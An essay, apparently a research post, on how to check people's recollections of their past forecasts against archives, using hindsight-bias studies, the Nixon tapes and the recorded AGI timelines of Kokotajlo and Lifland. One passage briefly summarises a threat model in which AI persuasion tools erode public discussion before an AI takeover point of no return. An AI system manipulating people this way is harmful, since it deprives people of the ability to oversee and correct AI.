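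It can be hard to tell a fair reading of an old forecast from a caveat the forecaster added in memory. "I never meant it as a precise date" could be either. The original wording helps if it shows how firmly the person stated the date. It also helps to ask whether the person makes the same allowance for others. Collins writes that Tetlock's experts wanted credit for their own near misses, but almost none offered it to rivals. Hedgehogs relied on the defences more than foxes did. Tetlock tried giving partial credit for near misses to see whether hedgehogs would catch up, but they did so only when the credit was implausibly generous.

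### Doctors, poker players and baseball fans

Research on other kinds of expertise is of limited use here because much of it doesn't test whether people remember their forecasts. Hertwig, Fanselow and Hoffrage (2003), in *Hindsight bias*, distinguish two designs. In a memory design, people make a judgment, learn the outcome and then recall the judgment. In a hypothetical design, people who already know the outcome say what they would have thought without knowing it. Only the memory design tests whether people can recall an earlier judgment, as a retrospective account requires.

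Studies of doctors tend to ask what they would have predicted, or how they rate other doctors' care, rather than what they remember predicting. In 1981 the psychologist Hal Arkes and colleagues gave physicians a case history with four possible diagnoses. Some were told the right one and asked what probabilities they would have assigned without knowing it. In a more recent study, *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, 191 doctors judged the care in four written cases. In three of them, the doctors rated the care as worse when the patient did badly. This is good evidence that doctors judge colleagues unfairly once they know the outcome, but it doesn't show much about how well they remember their own diagnoses.

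Studies that directly measure expertise disagree about whether experts show less hindsight bias. In *Domain Knowledge and Hindsight Bias among Poker Players*, players who rated themselves as more expert showed less bias. *The Effects of Expertise on the Hindsight Bias* (2016) found more bias among experts. Participants read an essay about baseball, then tried to answer questions as if they hadn't read it, and those who knew the most about baseball found this hardest. In a second experiment, people overestimated how likely they would have been to know an answer, especially on the topics they considered their best. This may be because they also had a stronger feeling of knowing on those topics.

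Both experiments in the baseball paper asked people what they would have predicted, not what they had predicted, which could explain part of the disagreement. People who predicted the 2012 US presidential election and later recalled their predictions showed less bias if they knew more about politics. Among people who only said what they would have predicted, knowledge made no significant difference. Perhaps experts are better at remembering judgments they actually made, but no better at imagining what they would have thought before learning a fact that fits easily with everything else they know.

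### What the meta-analyses found

The usual source for the claim that expertise reduces hindsight bias is *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), a meta-analysis of 122 studies. It found a small overall bias, with a correlation of 0.17, or about 0.35 standard deviations. Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies and found a similar mean effect of 0.39 standard deviations.

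Christensen-Szalanski and Willham tested the effect of expertise by labelling studies according to whether participants were familiar with the task. The bias was smaller in studies with familiar tasks, and Hertwig and colleagues give the correlation as 0.42, which is medium to large. However, this compares different studies, rather than experts and novices within the same study. Both meta-analyses also found unusually large effects for almanac questions, which ask for facts such as the length of a river. If the studies with unfamiliar tasks used more of these questions, the questions would explain part of the apparent benefit of expertise. None of the five main findings that Guilbault and colleagues report concerns expertise.

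Hertwig and colleagues suggest how knowledge could protect memory. In their model, people who can't retrieve an old judgment work it out again from what they know, but learning the outcome has filled some gaps in that knowledge. Their example is a colleague, Peter, who bet on Al Gore to win the 2000 US election and later remembered choosing George W. Bush. Peter might have known that people found Gore uncharismatic but not whether they found Bush charismatic. He would then have had to decide on something else, such as Gore belonging to the party in power. After Bush won, Peter would have assumed that Bush had charisma, and when he reconstructed his choice, he would have concluded that he had picked Bush. People who know more have fewer gaps for the outcome to fill. In computer simulations of the model, more knowledge did reduce hindsight bias, and even false knowledge could help.

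This may also explain why Tetlock's experts remembered so poorly. They knew a great deal about the Soviet Union, but in 1988 nobody knew how its institutions would hold up under reform, and they learned the answer only from the outcome. Similarly, AI researchers in 2019 understood neural networks far better than most people, but they did not know how much more a language model could do if it were a thousand times larger. If the model is right, their expertise should do more to protect their memory of technical judgments than of timelines, but nobody has tested this conjecture.

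### The missing study of AI researchers

No published study appears to have tested whether AI researchers or AI forecasters can recall forecasts they had put on record. Repeat surveys and expert panels collect new forecasts and compare them with the old ones, which shows how opinion has changed but not whether participants remember their earlier forecasts.

An existing panel could fill this gap cheaply. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, for example, has been putting questions to the same experts since 2025. In a later round, the organisers could ask members, without warning, what they had answered a year or more before. They would have to hide old answers on the panel's website and ask members whether they had looked anything up.

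The choice of questions matters most, because each kind separates different causes of error:

- On events that happened and events that did not, hindsight bias pulls memories in opposite directions. A general drift towards 50% would not follow that pattern.
- On unresolved questions where a member has changed their mind, there is no outcome to know, so a shift towards the present view points to belief-recall bias.
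- On unresolved questions where a member's view has stayed the same, errors give a rough measure of forgetting.

Members should give their current forecast before the recall question in half of the cases and after it in the other half, because stating the current forecast first might pull the memory towards it. The organisers could also ask beforehand whether members think their views have changed a lot, to test Ross's theory about people who assume stability and people who describe a conversion. They could also ask members to recall the panel's old median, to see whether they misremember their colleagues' forecasts as Tetlock's experts did.

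The study would not need to be very large. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, about 125 members answering one question each would give an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 5 points. Detecting an error as large as the one in the Soviet question would take only a handful of people. Panel members are used to giving probabilities and know that someone is recording them, so they might remember their forecasts better than a researcher who once mentioned a date in a talk.

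The organisers should show members their real forecasts, and ask them to comment, only after the recall questions. Some would explain why a failed forecast was nearly right. Their recollections would already be on record, so nobody could confuse the explanation with a failure of memory.

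## How is a recollection compared with an archive?

Without such a study, anyone checking a researcher's account can use only what that person published or said on a recording. The best-known comparison of this kind comes from the Watergate scandal.

### John Dean and the Nixon tapes

In June 1973 John Dean, President Nixon's former counsel, told a Senate committee about dozens of meetings he had attended, many of them about covering up the Watergate burglary. His opening statement ran to 245 pages, and some writers called him "the human tape recorder". The committee then learned that conversations in the Oval Office had been taped. In *John Dean's Memory*, the psychologist Ulric Neisser (1981) compared Dean's testimony with the transcripts of two of the meetings.

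The first meeting took place on 15 September 1972, the day a grand jury indicted only seven people, none of them senior. Dean testified that Nixon began by telling him he had done a good job, and that he warned Nixon the matter might one day unravel. The transcript contains neither that opening nor that warning. Dean instead assured Nixon that "nothing is going to come crashing down" before the election. Nixon did praise him later in the meeting, for "putting your fingers in the leaks", but Dean's testimony leaves out that memorable phrase.

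Dean remembered the meeting of 21 March 1973 much better, at least its first hour, when he delivered a report he had prepared. He correctly remembered telling Nixon about a cancer on the presidency, though he added a line he had not said about it killing the president. He also remembered Nixon saying that a million dollars for the burglars would be no problem. Nixon said this several times on 21 March, but Dean placed it in a meeting eight days earlier, whose transcript contains nothing like it.

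Neisser found that Dean remembered even the gist of the conversations poorly, except where he had rehearsed it or heard it repeatedly. But Dean was right about the situation behind the conversations, which was that there was a cover-up and Nixon knew about it and wanted it to succeed. Neisser called such memories "repisodic" because what feels like the memory of one episode stands for a repeated series of them.

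AI researchers probably have memories like this too. Suppose one of them says, "I told everyone at a conference in 2017 that bigger networks would be enough." The researcher may have held that view and said so often, but never at that conference. A checker should judge the wording, the gist, the occasion and the general view separately. The general view usually matters most, although the occasion matters a great deal if the researcher claims to have been first.

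### Fixing the claim before searching

A checker should start by copying out the exact words of the account. Pohl, Bayen and colleagues (2018) give an example in *Age Differences in Processes Underlying Hindsight Bias*. In 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, said that no terrorist state posed a "greater or more immediate threat" than Saddam Hussein's Iraq. In 2004, after nobody had found weapons of mass destruction there, he denied having used the phrase "immediate threat". Pohl and colleagues take this as hindsight bias and suggest that he could not remember saying it. But he could also have meant that a threat can be more immediate than others without being immediate, or he may have remembered and dodged the question. A reader who had only a paraphrase, such as "Rumsfeld denied calling Iraq a threat", could not weigh these possibilities.

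The question that prompted the account also belongs in the notes, because part of a hindsight answer may reflect what people think they are being asked. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, asked people to judge the probability of the same outcomes several times under different instructions. When people who already knew the outcome were told to judge from a position of foresight, their estimates went down again. A researcher might likewise answer "When did you realise this was coming?" differently from "What date would you have given in 2019?"

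Checkers should next identify whether the claim concerns a number, a ranking, an argument or a reason. They should also separate claims about what someone expected from claims about what anyone could have expected. In the study by Groß and Bayen, people's memories of their own expectations moved towards the outcome, while their ratings of how foreseeable and inevitable it was moved the other way.

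The checker then writes down what would confirm the account and what would contradict it. Suppose a researcher says in 2026, "In 2019 I thought we'd get AGI around 2040," and now has a median of 2031. The checker might decide that a median stated in 2018 to 2020 would confirm the account if it fell between 2037 and 2043 and contradict it otherwise, and that a date for some other milestone would do neither. Without a rule like this, the checker could use a comment such as "probably not before mid-century, though the 2030s wouldn't shock me" to support almost any verdict.

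A checker who finds halfway through that a rule is a bad one should change it and explain why. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, the researchers had planned to measure hindsight bias by subtracting people's earlier confidence from the confidence they remembered. They then realised that this would show only whether people remembered being more confident than they were, not whether their memories had moved towards how well they actually did. They changed the measure and explained why.

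### Searching and dating the record

The checker should search posts, comments, papers, talks and forecasts, and look as hard for statements that contradict the account as for ones that support it. For the researcher above, that means searching for "2040" but also for "2050", "decades away", "human-level" and other terms people used in 2019.

Willison (2026), in *Profiling Hacker News users based on their comments*, explains how to fetch a person's last 1,000 comments on Hacker News, a technology forum, with a single request. If the person comments a lot, those comments may not go back as far as 2019, so the sample can miss the relevant years entirely.

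Recordings take longer to check than written records. According to History News Network, the John F. Kennedy presidential library once estimated that accurately transcribing a one-hour tape takes about a hundred hours. Podcasts have better sound, and software can quickly produce a usable transcript, but a checker should still listen to any passage that matters. Published transcripts can also be disputed. History News Network's *The Disputed Nixon-Dean Watergate Transcript* discusses an allegation that the historian Stanley Kutler combined two separate conversations in his book of Nixon transcripts.

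A page can show its original date but contain later edits, so a checker needs to verify when the text was written as well as what it says. Wikipedia makes this unusually easy because it saves every edit as a separate version. For a blog post, the checker can look for copies that other sites saved at the time, quotations in early replies, or, in rare cases, a hash commitment.

Failed searches belong in the write-up, with enough detail for someone else to repeat them. "I read all 340 of the researcher's forum comments from 2018 to 2020, and none gives a date for AGI" is much more useful than "I found nothing." A failed search counts more against the account if the person wrote a lot about the subject. If someone published forty posts on timelines without mentioning a date near 2040, that counts somewhat against the account, but if they wrote only about computer vision, it hardly counts.

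### Reading old text without knowing the account

Before comparing dates, the checker has to make sure they refer to the same thing. The 2019 comment may give a mode where the later account gives a median. It may define AGI as a machine that can do every job, or include a condition such as "if funding continues". If the definitions differ and nothing in the record connects them, the checker should judge the account untested.

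People who have not seen the account should then read the old text. The checker can remove the author's name, mix the passage with others from the same period, and ask at least two coders for the earliest, most likely and latest median date that would fit it. If one coder says 2045 and another says 2070, the passage is too vague to test a recollection of 2040. The checker should find this out before anyone argues about the researcher's honesty. Famous passages are hard to disguise, so the checker should also ask coders whether they recognised any.

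Psychologists have used a similar method on Wikipedia. In *Wikipedia outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias*, Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues (2019) studied a state election. They surveyed one group of people before and after the result. Other people rated how strongly versions of the Wikipedia article from before and after the result suggested a particular outcome and made it look foreseeable and inevitable. The people surveyed showed hindsight bias, but the article did not, and a Bayesian analysis substantially supported the absence of bias in the article.

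The raters' own bias could have led them to read hindsight into the article, so Oeberst and colleagues controlled for it in their analysis. This is the study's most useful feature for checking AI researchers' accounts. Checkers rarely have enough coders to do the same statistically, but they can at least record what each coder now thinks about timelines.

The study covers only one election, so its evidence about Wikipedia is narrower than its title. Earlier research had found hindsight bias in articles about disasters but not in articles about other kinds of events. In *I knew it all along*, von der Beck (2018) found that authors with more hindsight bias wrote more biased articles, and that reading a biased article could increase the reader's own bias. A checker should therefore read the comments from 2019 before anyone's retrospective about them.

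### Scoring a remembered number

For numbers, the recall shift measures how far a memory has moved from the record towards the present view:

recall shift = (recalled − recorded) / (present − recorded)

Psychologists have used this measure since the 1980s, usually with the right answer to a question in place of the present view. Suppose the search finds that the researcher's median in 2019 was 2050. The researcher remembers 2040 and now says 2031, so the shift is

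(2040 − 2050) / (2031 − 2050) = −10 / −19 = 0.53.

If the researcher had instead remembered 2060, the shift would be −0.53, because the remembered move would be 29 years and the real one was 19.

An event that has happened counts as 100%, so a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance and remembers giving it 25% has a shift of (25 − 10) / (100 − 10) = 0.17. An event that did not happen by the deadline counts as 0%, so a forecaster who gave it 10% and remembers giving it 5% has a shift of (5 − 10) / (0 − 10) = 0.5.

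The index is unreliable when the person has barely changed their mind. If a median moved from 2050 to 2048 and the researcher remembers the original as 2045, the shift is 2.5, which makes a five-year error look dramatic. If the median has not moved at all, the formula divides by zero. Bernstein, Erdfelder and colleagues (2011), in *Hindsight Bias From 3 to 95 Years of Age*, used an index that is less sensitive to outliers. They calculated how much closer the remembered answer was to the truth than the original answer had been, divided by the spread of everyone's answers to that question, and subtracted a baseline for ordinary forgetting. A single researcher's median has no such spread or baseline, so it is sensible to report the raw error in years next to the shift.

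Small probabilities cause a different problem. A forecaster who gave an event 1% and remembers 10% after it happened has a shift of only 0.09, the same as someone who gave it 50% and remembers 54.5%. Yet the first forecaster now remembers treating as a serious possibility something they had nearly ruled out. The checker should give both the original and remembered probabilities so readers can see the difference.

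Often the record contains several values, or the recollection is a range. If the researcher's median was 2055 in January 2019 and 2045 that December, "in 2019" could refer to either. For a remembered median of 2040, the shift would then be 0.63 or 0.36. The checker should calculate the shift for each value, unless the rule written down beforehand picks one. For a recollection such as "2035 to 2045", the checker can calculate the shift at both ends.

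Even a cleanly measured shift in a person's recollection does not show what caused it. Pohl and colleagues point out that such measures combine three processes: forgetting the original answer because of the new one, reconstructing a forgotten answer with the new one in mind, and giving the new answer as if it were the old one. Blank and colleagues also note that measures of hindsight bias can be unreliable for individuals. One shift on one question is therefore very weak evidence of how well a person generally remembers their past views.

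### Rival explanations of a mismatch

Suppose the researcher remembers 2040 but the record shows 2050. The mismatch could have happened in at least five ways, each of which suggests a different test.

- The researcher may have misremembered. The test is a small version of the one suggested for the expert panel: before showing any records, ask about several other old views, some that have changed and some that have not.
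- The words may have changed their meaning. Perhaps "AGI" meant a machine that could do all physical and mental work in 2019, and now means one that can do office work. The checker can look for a definition from 2019 and ask the researcher to date both milestones today. If the two dates are ten years apart, the mismatch may have nothing to do with memory.
- The researcher may have held a belief they never published. A private email or a dated note could show this, and so could a decision, such as turning down a long project because AGI would arrive first.
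- The researcher may have been guarded in public. The test is to compare what they told different audiences in the same month. If they wrote 2050 in a grant proposal but 2040 to a close colleague, the account holds up well.
- The checker may have misread the old text. The blind coders are one test of this. Another is to read the whole thread, since the researcher may have been joking, summarising someone else's view or answering a hypothetical question.

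The explanations about unpublished beliefs and guarded speech are the easiest to abuse, because nearly any forecast could have differed from what the researcher privately believed. They should count for little without evidence from the time. Notes taken at the time would be much better evidence than colleagues' memories. Vanderbilt University's *Brown-Schmidt's study shows benefits, limits of contemporaneous notetaking on memory for conversation* (2023) reports that, a week after a conversation, both partners accurately recalled only 4.7% of the ideas in it. Two colleagues who agree about a lunch in 2019 may also agree because they have discussed it since.

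The researcher should have a chance to reply before the checker publishes a verdict. They may know of a document the search missed, or be able to explain a term that was obvious to readers in 2019. The checker should begin with an open question, such as "What did you mean by AGI here?", because pressing for specifics can make a recollection less accurate. When Senator Howard Baker pressed Dean for Nixon's exact words, Dean admitted that he couldn't recall one remark. After more questions, he said another was close to the exact language, but it isn't in the transcript. Neisser thinks the exchange may have made Dean more credible overall.

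A reply is also a new retrospective account. If the researcher says, "Yes, 2050 was my public number, and privately I was at 2040," the reply is worth printing in full, but it is not a statement from 2019. The checker should keep the original account, the record and the reply separate, so that readers can see which account the researcher gave before seeing the evidence.

### The checker's own hindsight

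Checkers know what has happened in AI since 2019, and they can't simply ignore it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this problem in 1975 with a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. According to von der Beck, some participants read that the British had won, some that the Gurkhas had won, and some that the war had ended in stalemate. They then tried to ignore the ending and judge how likely each outcome had been, but they still rated the ending they had read as more likely than the others. In another of Fischhoff's experiments, people tried to judge as someone who didn't know the outcome would have, which is very close to what a checker does, and they also failed.

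Knowing what happened later can distort how a reader judges an old document. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 warned in its report that "the path of what happened is so brightly lit" that everything else falls into shadow. It quoted Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." Bernstein and colleagues cite both passages. An AI post from 2019 might list ten things that could matter in the next decade, with larger language models sixth. A reader today will notice the sixth item and may call the author prescient. They might also call another author foolish for giving large models a 20% chance of leading to AGI, although 20% could have been quite high at the time.

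Anyone who reports the sixth item should also report the other nine. Other people's forecasts from that year also help, because without them there is no way to tell whether an author was unusual.

Hindsight bias may affect how a checker judges old forecasts of AGI, even though nobody knows the outcome yet. Von der Beck found that a plausible guess about what had happened produced about as much hindsight bias as definite knowledge. Those experiments concerned events that had already taken place, so the result may not carry over completely. Still, a checker who is sure that AGI will arrive by 2030 could easily find a forecast of 2060 sillier than it was.

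Warnings do little to reduce this. Blank and colleagues report that considering how things could have turned out differently sometimes helps more, but a sizeable reduction usually takes great effort. A checker could try imagining that progress in language models stalled in 2021, writing a page on why, using only what people knew in 2019, and then rereading the forecast.

The checker's bias can also be measured. In *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022) gave groups of doctors the same case history with three different endings: a suicide, a homicide, or no serious incident. In a similar test on an AI archive, one set of coders could read the 2019 passage alone, another could read it with the researcher's real account, and a third with an invented account claiming the opposite. If the three sets of coders date the passage differently,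 the accounts are affecting how coders read the passage.

Neisser's study would have benefited from a test like this. He acknowledged knowing its outcome in advance, because the Watergate trials had already vindicated Dean. He had decent reasons to think Dean honest, since the real September conversation was as incriminating for Nixon as the one Dean described, and Dean sometimes admitted to not remembering. But Neisser might not have found the same deeper truth in the testimony if the trials had gone the other way. A reader who believed Dean was a liar could have seen the invented praise and warning as proof.

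### Language models as searchers and graders

Reading ten years of someone's comments is tedious, but language models can now do it cheaply. In December 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, used one to grade Hacker News discussions from December 2015, including a thread about the announcement of OpenAI. His program, described in *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight* (Karpathy, 2025), downloaded the 30 front-page articles for each of the month's 31 days, together with the comments, and sent each thread to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Thinking model. The prompt asked the model to research what had happened since, name the "most prescient" and "most wrong" comments, and grade individual commenters. The 930 queries took about an hour and cost about $58, or 6 cents a thread.

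Karpathy built this project in about three hours, mostly by having another model write the code, and he does not present it as a controlled study. It works well for finding interesting old comments, but as a way of scoring people it has most of the problems that blind coding is meant to avoid. The model saw the usernames, and the prompt told it to use hindsight. Asking for a "most prescient" comment also makes the model more likely to name one in every thread, even if nobody there predicted anything. Karpathy spent a few hours browsing the results but reports no comparison with human graders.

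Some of the grades are for things other than foresight. The project's *Hall of Fame* ranks commenters by their average grade, and the top one has 25 grades averaging 3.83, an A−. One of this person's A+ grades is for being "clear-eyed" about the complexity of the programming language Go and giving a good example about performance. The comment may well have been excellent, but it isn't clearly a forecast. The ranking therefore partly measures how knowledgeable commenters were.

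A checker can do better by splitting the work between the model and people. The checker asks the model to list every forecast in a text, with its date, milestone, probability and exact wording, without telling it who wrote the text or what the writer now claims. People then compare the list with the account. To test the grading for bias, the checker can swap the usernames and run the query again, since the grades should not change.

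Blinding the model to events is harder, because a recent model's training data covers them. Using an older model whose training data ends before the outcome avoids this problem for forecasts from about 2023 onwards. Models from 2019 were too weak to help with earlier forecasts.

Models can also miss relevant comments, which matters most when the checker wants to report that a search found nothing. To estimate how many were missed, the checker can read a random sample of the comments that the model passed over. If 200 of them contain no forecast, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 1.5% of all the passed-over comments do. If there are 5,000 such comments, up to about 75 could still contain forecasts, so an empty search result is weaker evidence than it seems.

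Finally, the checker has to compare every quotation with the original. Karpathy wrote that he had been grading the old threads in his head when he realised that a language model "might actually be a lot better at this task". Feedbagel's *Using LLMs to Retrospectively Analyze and Grade Decade-Old Hacker News Predictions*, a summary of the post, lists this sentence among its "key quotes" but ends it with "able to do this systematically at scale". Karpathy may have edited the post after someone copied it, but a misquotation seems more likely. The altered version reads naturally, so a checker would have to search the original to notice the change.

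## How well do accounts of past AI timelines match the record?

Few forecasters have published as much about their own changing timelines as Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. On 27 January 2026, the AI Futures Project posted a history of their median forecasts, often including the sentence a median was based on. The group wrote it to correct newspaper reports, but it is also useful for testing memory, because readers can see which medians come from statements made at the time, which the group inferred from forecasts of something else, and which are recollections.

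### Kokotajlo's medians

In this table, "quotation" means words that Kokotajlo or his group wrote at the time.

| Date | Median for AGI | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2017 | Unknown | No numerical record |
| 2018 | 2070 | Inferred from 30% by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Inferred from 40% by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Quotation, about a "point of no return" |
| August 2021 | 2029 | Memory, from December 2022 |
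| Early 2022 | 2029 | Memory, from after he joined OpenAI |
| December 2022 | 2027 | Quotation, without the number 2027 |
| November 2023 | 2027 | Quotation, about automating remote jobs |
| January 2024 | 2027 | No quotation |
| February 2024 | 2027 | Quotation |
| January 2025 | 2027 | Quotation |
| February 2025 | 2028 | Quotation |
| April 2025 | 2028 | Quotation, about an "intelligence explosion" |
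| August 2025 | End of 2029 | Quotation |
| November 2025 | 2030 | Quotation |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | Published forecast |

The evidence gets much better in 2023. For the six medians before then, the AI Futures Project never quotes Kokotajlo stating a median for AGI at the time. Its figures of 2070 for 2018 and 2050 for early 2020 are guesses based on the probabilities he gave for machines matching humans by 2040, which were 30% and 40%. If the chance were the same every year, those probabilities would give medians of about 2061 and 2047. The two probabilities establish only that both medians were later than 2040.

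The 2018 entry also includes a recollection of how Kokotajlo interpreted the forecasting question. An AI weaker than the group's definition of AGI might have been enough to settle the question, but the group says he took it to mean something close to that definition. No quotation supports this recollection.

In December 2022, Kokotajlo wrote that his timelines "have shortened somewhat" since August 2021, when his median was something like 2029. That sentence doesn't give his new median, but in February 2025 he wrote that his median had moved to 2028, "up from the 2027 it's been at since 2022". His statements from November 2023, February 2024 and January 2025 all give 2027, although the first is about remote jobs. His 2025 account therefore matches the record well from late 2023, and the December 2022 sentence is at least consistent with it on the direction. The number was easy to remember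 because it stayed the same for two years and he kept repeating it.

Kokotajlo's memory of a 2029 median in August 2021 is harder to assess. By the time he wrote it down, his median was apparently about 2027, so belief-recall bias would have made the old one seem earlier than it was. The students who read about spanking remembered their old beliefs as roughly two-thirds of the way to their new ones. If Kokotajlo's memory had shifted that much, his true median in 2021 would have been 2033. That would still have been short for 2021, when Lifland's median was about 2060.

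The story Kokotajlo published that month, *What 2026 Looks Like*, provides a weak independent check. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had been trying to make his best guess. The story runs to 2026 without reaching AGI, which fits a median of 2029 but would fit 2033 or 2040 just as well.

### When did Kokotajlo join OpenAI?

The history gives two dates for when Kokotajlo joined OpenAI, which should be easy to remember. It quotes him as saying his median was 2029 "when I joined OpenAI in early 2022", but its December 2022 entry says he arrived "in late 2022". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he was hired a year after the August 2021 story, or around August 2022, which fits "late" slightly better than "early". None of these sources is an employment record, so the date remains uncertain.

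The date Kokotajlo joined matters because the group mentions the new job and the drop to 2027 in the same sentence, which suggests that the job led to the drop. If he joined early in 2022, he worked there for most of a year before his median fell. If he joined late in the year, the 2029 median he remembers having on arrival also dates from late 2022, and it fell by two years within a few months at most. ChatGPT also came out on 30 November 2022, so the job wouldn't be the only possible cause.

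(There is a similar wobble over when work on *AI 2027* began. One entry dates the first draft of what became the scenario to January 2024, while the quotation from April 2025 mentions "the beginning of the project last summer". Both could be right if an early draft turned into a larger project.)

### A median of 2030 for what?

Some years after Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on transformative AI, Kokotajlo recalled in a forum discussion that he had gone through her spreadsheet, changed each parameter to what he thought was right, and got "something like median 2030 at the end". He added "iirc" (if I recall correctly).

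In the nearest archived statement, from November 2020, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that the "point of no return" would happen by 2030. This looks like a perfect match at first sight, but the point of no return is a different event from the arrival of AGI. A month earlier, *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (Kokotajlo, 2020) had defined it as the point at which people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose most of their ability to do so. In one of his scenarios, AI persuasion tools damage public discussion so badly that people can no longer take the risk seriously. None of this requires AGI, and he argued that the point of no return could come years before it.

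So his median for AGI in November 2020 was probably later than 2030, yet the history enters 2030 as the AGI median. If he expected a gap of three years, the entry should be 2033. If he expected only a few months, it is close enough. His recollection of the spreadsheet concerns transformative AI, which is different again. It is compatible with the November statement, and I would be surprised<br>

 if the two were unrelated, but neither can confirm the other. The edited spreadsheet would settle what he calculated, if a dated copy survives.

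This confusion is still common. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists six things people may be counting down to when they discuss timelines, and distinguishes the point of no return from the arrival of any particular AI system.

### Lifland's medians and forgotten reasons

| Date | Median for AGI | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2020 | Unknown | Gave 2041 for "weakly general AI" in 2020 |
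| 2021 | 2060 | Memory, about transformative AI |
| July 2022 | 2050 | Quotation |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Answer to a workshop survey |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | No quotation |
| December 2024 | 2032 | No quotation |
| April 2025 | 2031 | Inferred from his median for a superhuman coder |
| July 2025 | 2033 | No quotation |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Linked statement |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | Published forecast |

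Lifland is "not sure" what he thought about AGI in 2020, except that his date was probably later than 2041. The 2060 figure is also weaker evidence of his view than it looks, because it comes from Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of the funder Open Philanthropy. Lifland recalled that his own earlier timelines had been roughly similar to Karnofsky's.

In July 2022 he recorded a new median and attributed the change to having badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. For the next two changes, from 2050 to 2038 and then to 2035, he writes "I forget" and offers partial guesses. These two changes account for 15 of the 29 years by which his median fell between 2021 and April 2025, so the best available explanation for about half of the fall is his partial guesses.

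This admission makes the rest of Lifland's account more credible, because he could have named GPT-4 as the cause without mentioning his doubt, and nobody could have contradicted him.

### From December 2030 back to 2027

Both men changed their forecasts again in 2026. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved their medians for AGI about a year and a half earlier, to roughly mid-2029 for Kokotajlo and mid-2033 for Lifland. They had seen faster progress in AI coding than they expected.

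In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. A reader commenting on the update put Kokotajlo's median less than two and a half years away, or before about February 2029.

In the same update, the forecasters acknowledged that they had never been clear about whether their forecasts allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. Their supplementary documents implied that the forecasts did, but in practice the forecasters hadn't thought much about it, and some had assumed the opposite. They decided that forecasts from then on would assume the fastest technically feasible progress, and edited the documents to match. Medians from before and after August 2026 are therefore not strictly comparable, and the edited documents are no longer a reliable guide to what the forecasters meant earlier.

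The biggest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. At that milestone, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without AI ones. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors' probabilities that AGI, as the group defines it, would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. The main reason for the change was a report in which the research organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically.

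Kokotajlo's median was 2027 in January 2025 and December 2030 a year later. By the end of 2026, it had moved most of the way back to 2027. The full title of the November post ends with "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", so in a few years it will be tempting to remember that the group said 2027 all along. That account would be off by about three years for January 2026.

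Summaries from this period could also mislead later readers. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reported on 27 November that Kokotajlo saw a more than 50% chance of AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. A few paragraphs later, Patel wrote that Kokotajlo "of course, expects superintelligence next year". Both may be accurate, but the second, a host's paraphrase, sounds much more certain.

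Forecasters can have trouble stating even their current median. In the comments on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster described their own views as between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, and closer to Kokotajlo's on coding. After looking at the numbers more carefully, the same person reported being close to Lifland on both coding and AGI, and remarked that these views "aren't that stable on reflection". Since people can be wrong about their current median, a difference of a year or two between the median they remember and the one they gave at the time is weak evidence of a bad memory.

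### How 2027 became 2034

In a note added to *AI 2027* and dated 22 November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain that 2027 was their most likely year when they published and that their medians were "somewhat longer". The record supports this, though Lifland's median was four years later, which is more than "somewhat" suggests. Lifland gave AXRP a similar account in August 2026, but by then he had co-written the history, so his answer is weak evidence of what he remembered unaided.

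Newspapers that compared the old most likely year with a new median overstated the delay. Some also treated the default result of the group's forecasting model as Kokotajlo's view, although the website was using Lifland's settings. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* contrasts a prediction of 2027 with superintelligence "closer to 2034", an apparent change of about seven years.

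| Comparison | Old date | New date | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median, then and now | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median, then and now | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |
| Old most likely year, Kokotajlo's new median | 2027 | December 2030 | About 3.5 years |
| Old scenario year, superintelligence date in the press | 2027 | 2034 | About 7 years |

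Except in the last row, the calculations treat a bare year as the middle of that year, as the group does. Only the first two rows compare equivalent forecasts. The last row changes the statistic and the milestone, and probably the forecaster too. The direction was right in every case, since both men had moved to later dates. A reader who saw only the last comparison would think Kokotajlo's forecast had moved almost three times as far as it had.

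eWeek did pass on Kokotajlo's point that 2027 had never been a certainty, but described it as "only a central estimate". That sounds like a median, and Kokotajlo had written that the group's timelines were already longer than 2027 on publication.

During a later argument about the scenario's title, Kokotajlo recalled that he had for a while argued for *What Superintelligence Looks Like* as his preferred title. He then found the survey that the team had used to choose a name, in which he had ranked *What 2027 Looks Like* first, *Crunchtime 2027* second and *What Superintelligence Looks Like* third. He added that, with hindsight, only the third would have been better than the title the team chose. He had therefore remembered more support for the option he now liked best than the survey shows, as belief-recall bias predicts. But the team ran the survey after a lot of discussion, and he may have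 preferred that title at some earlier point.

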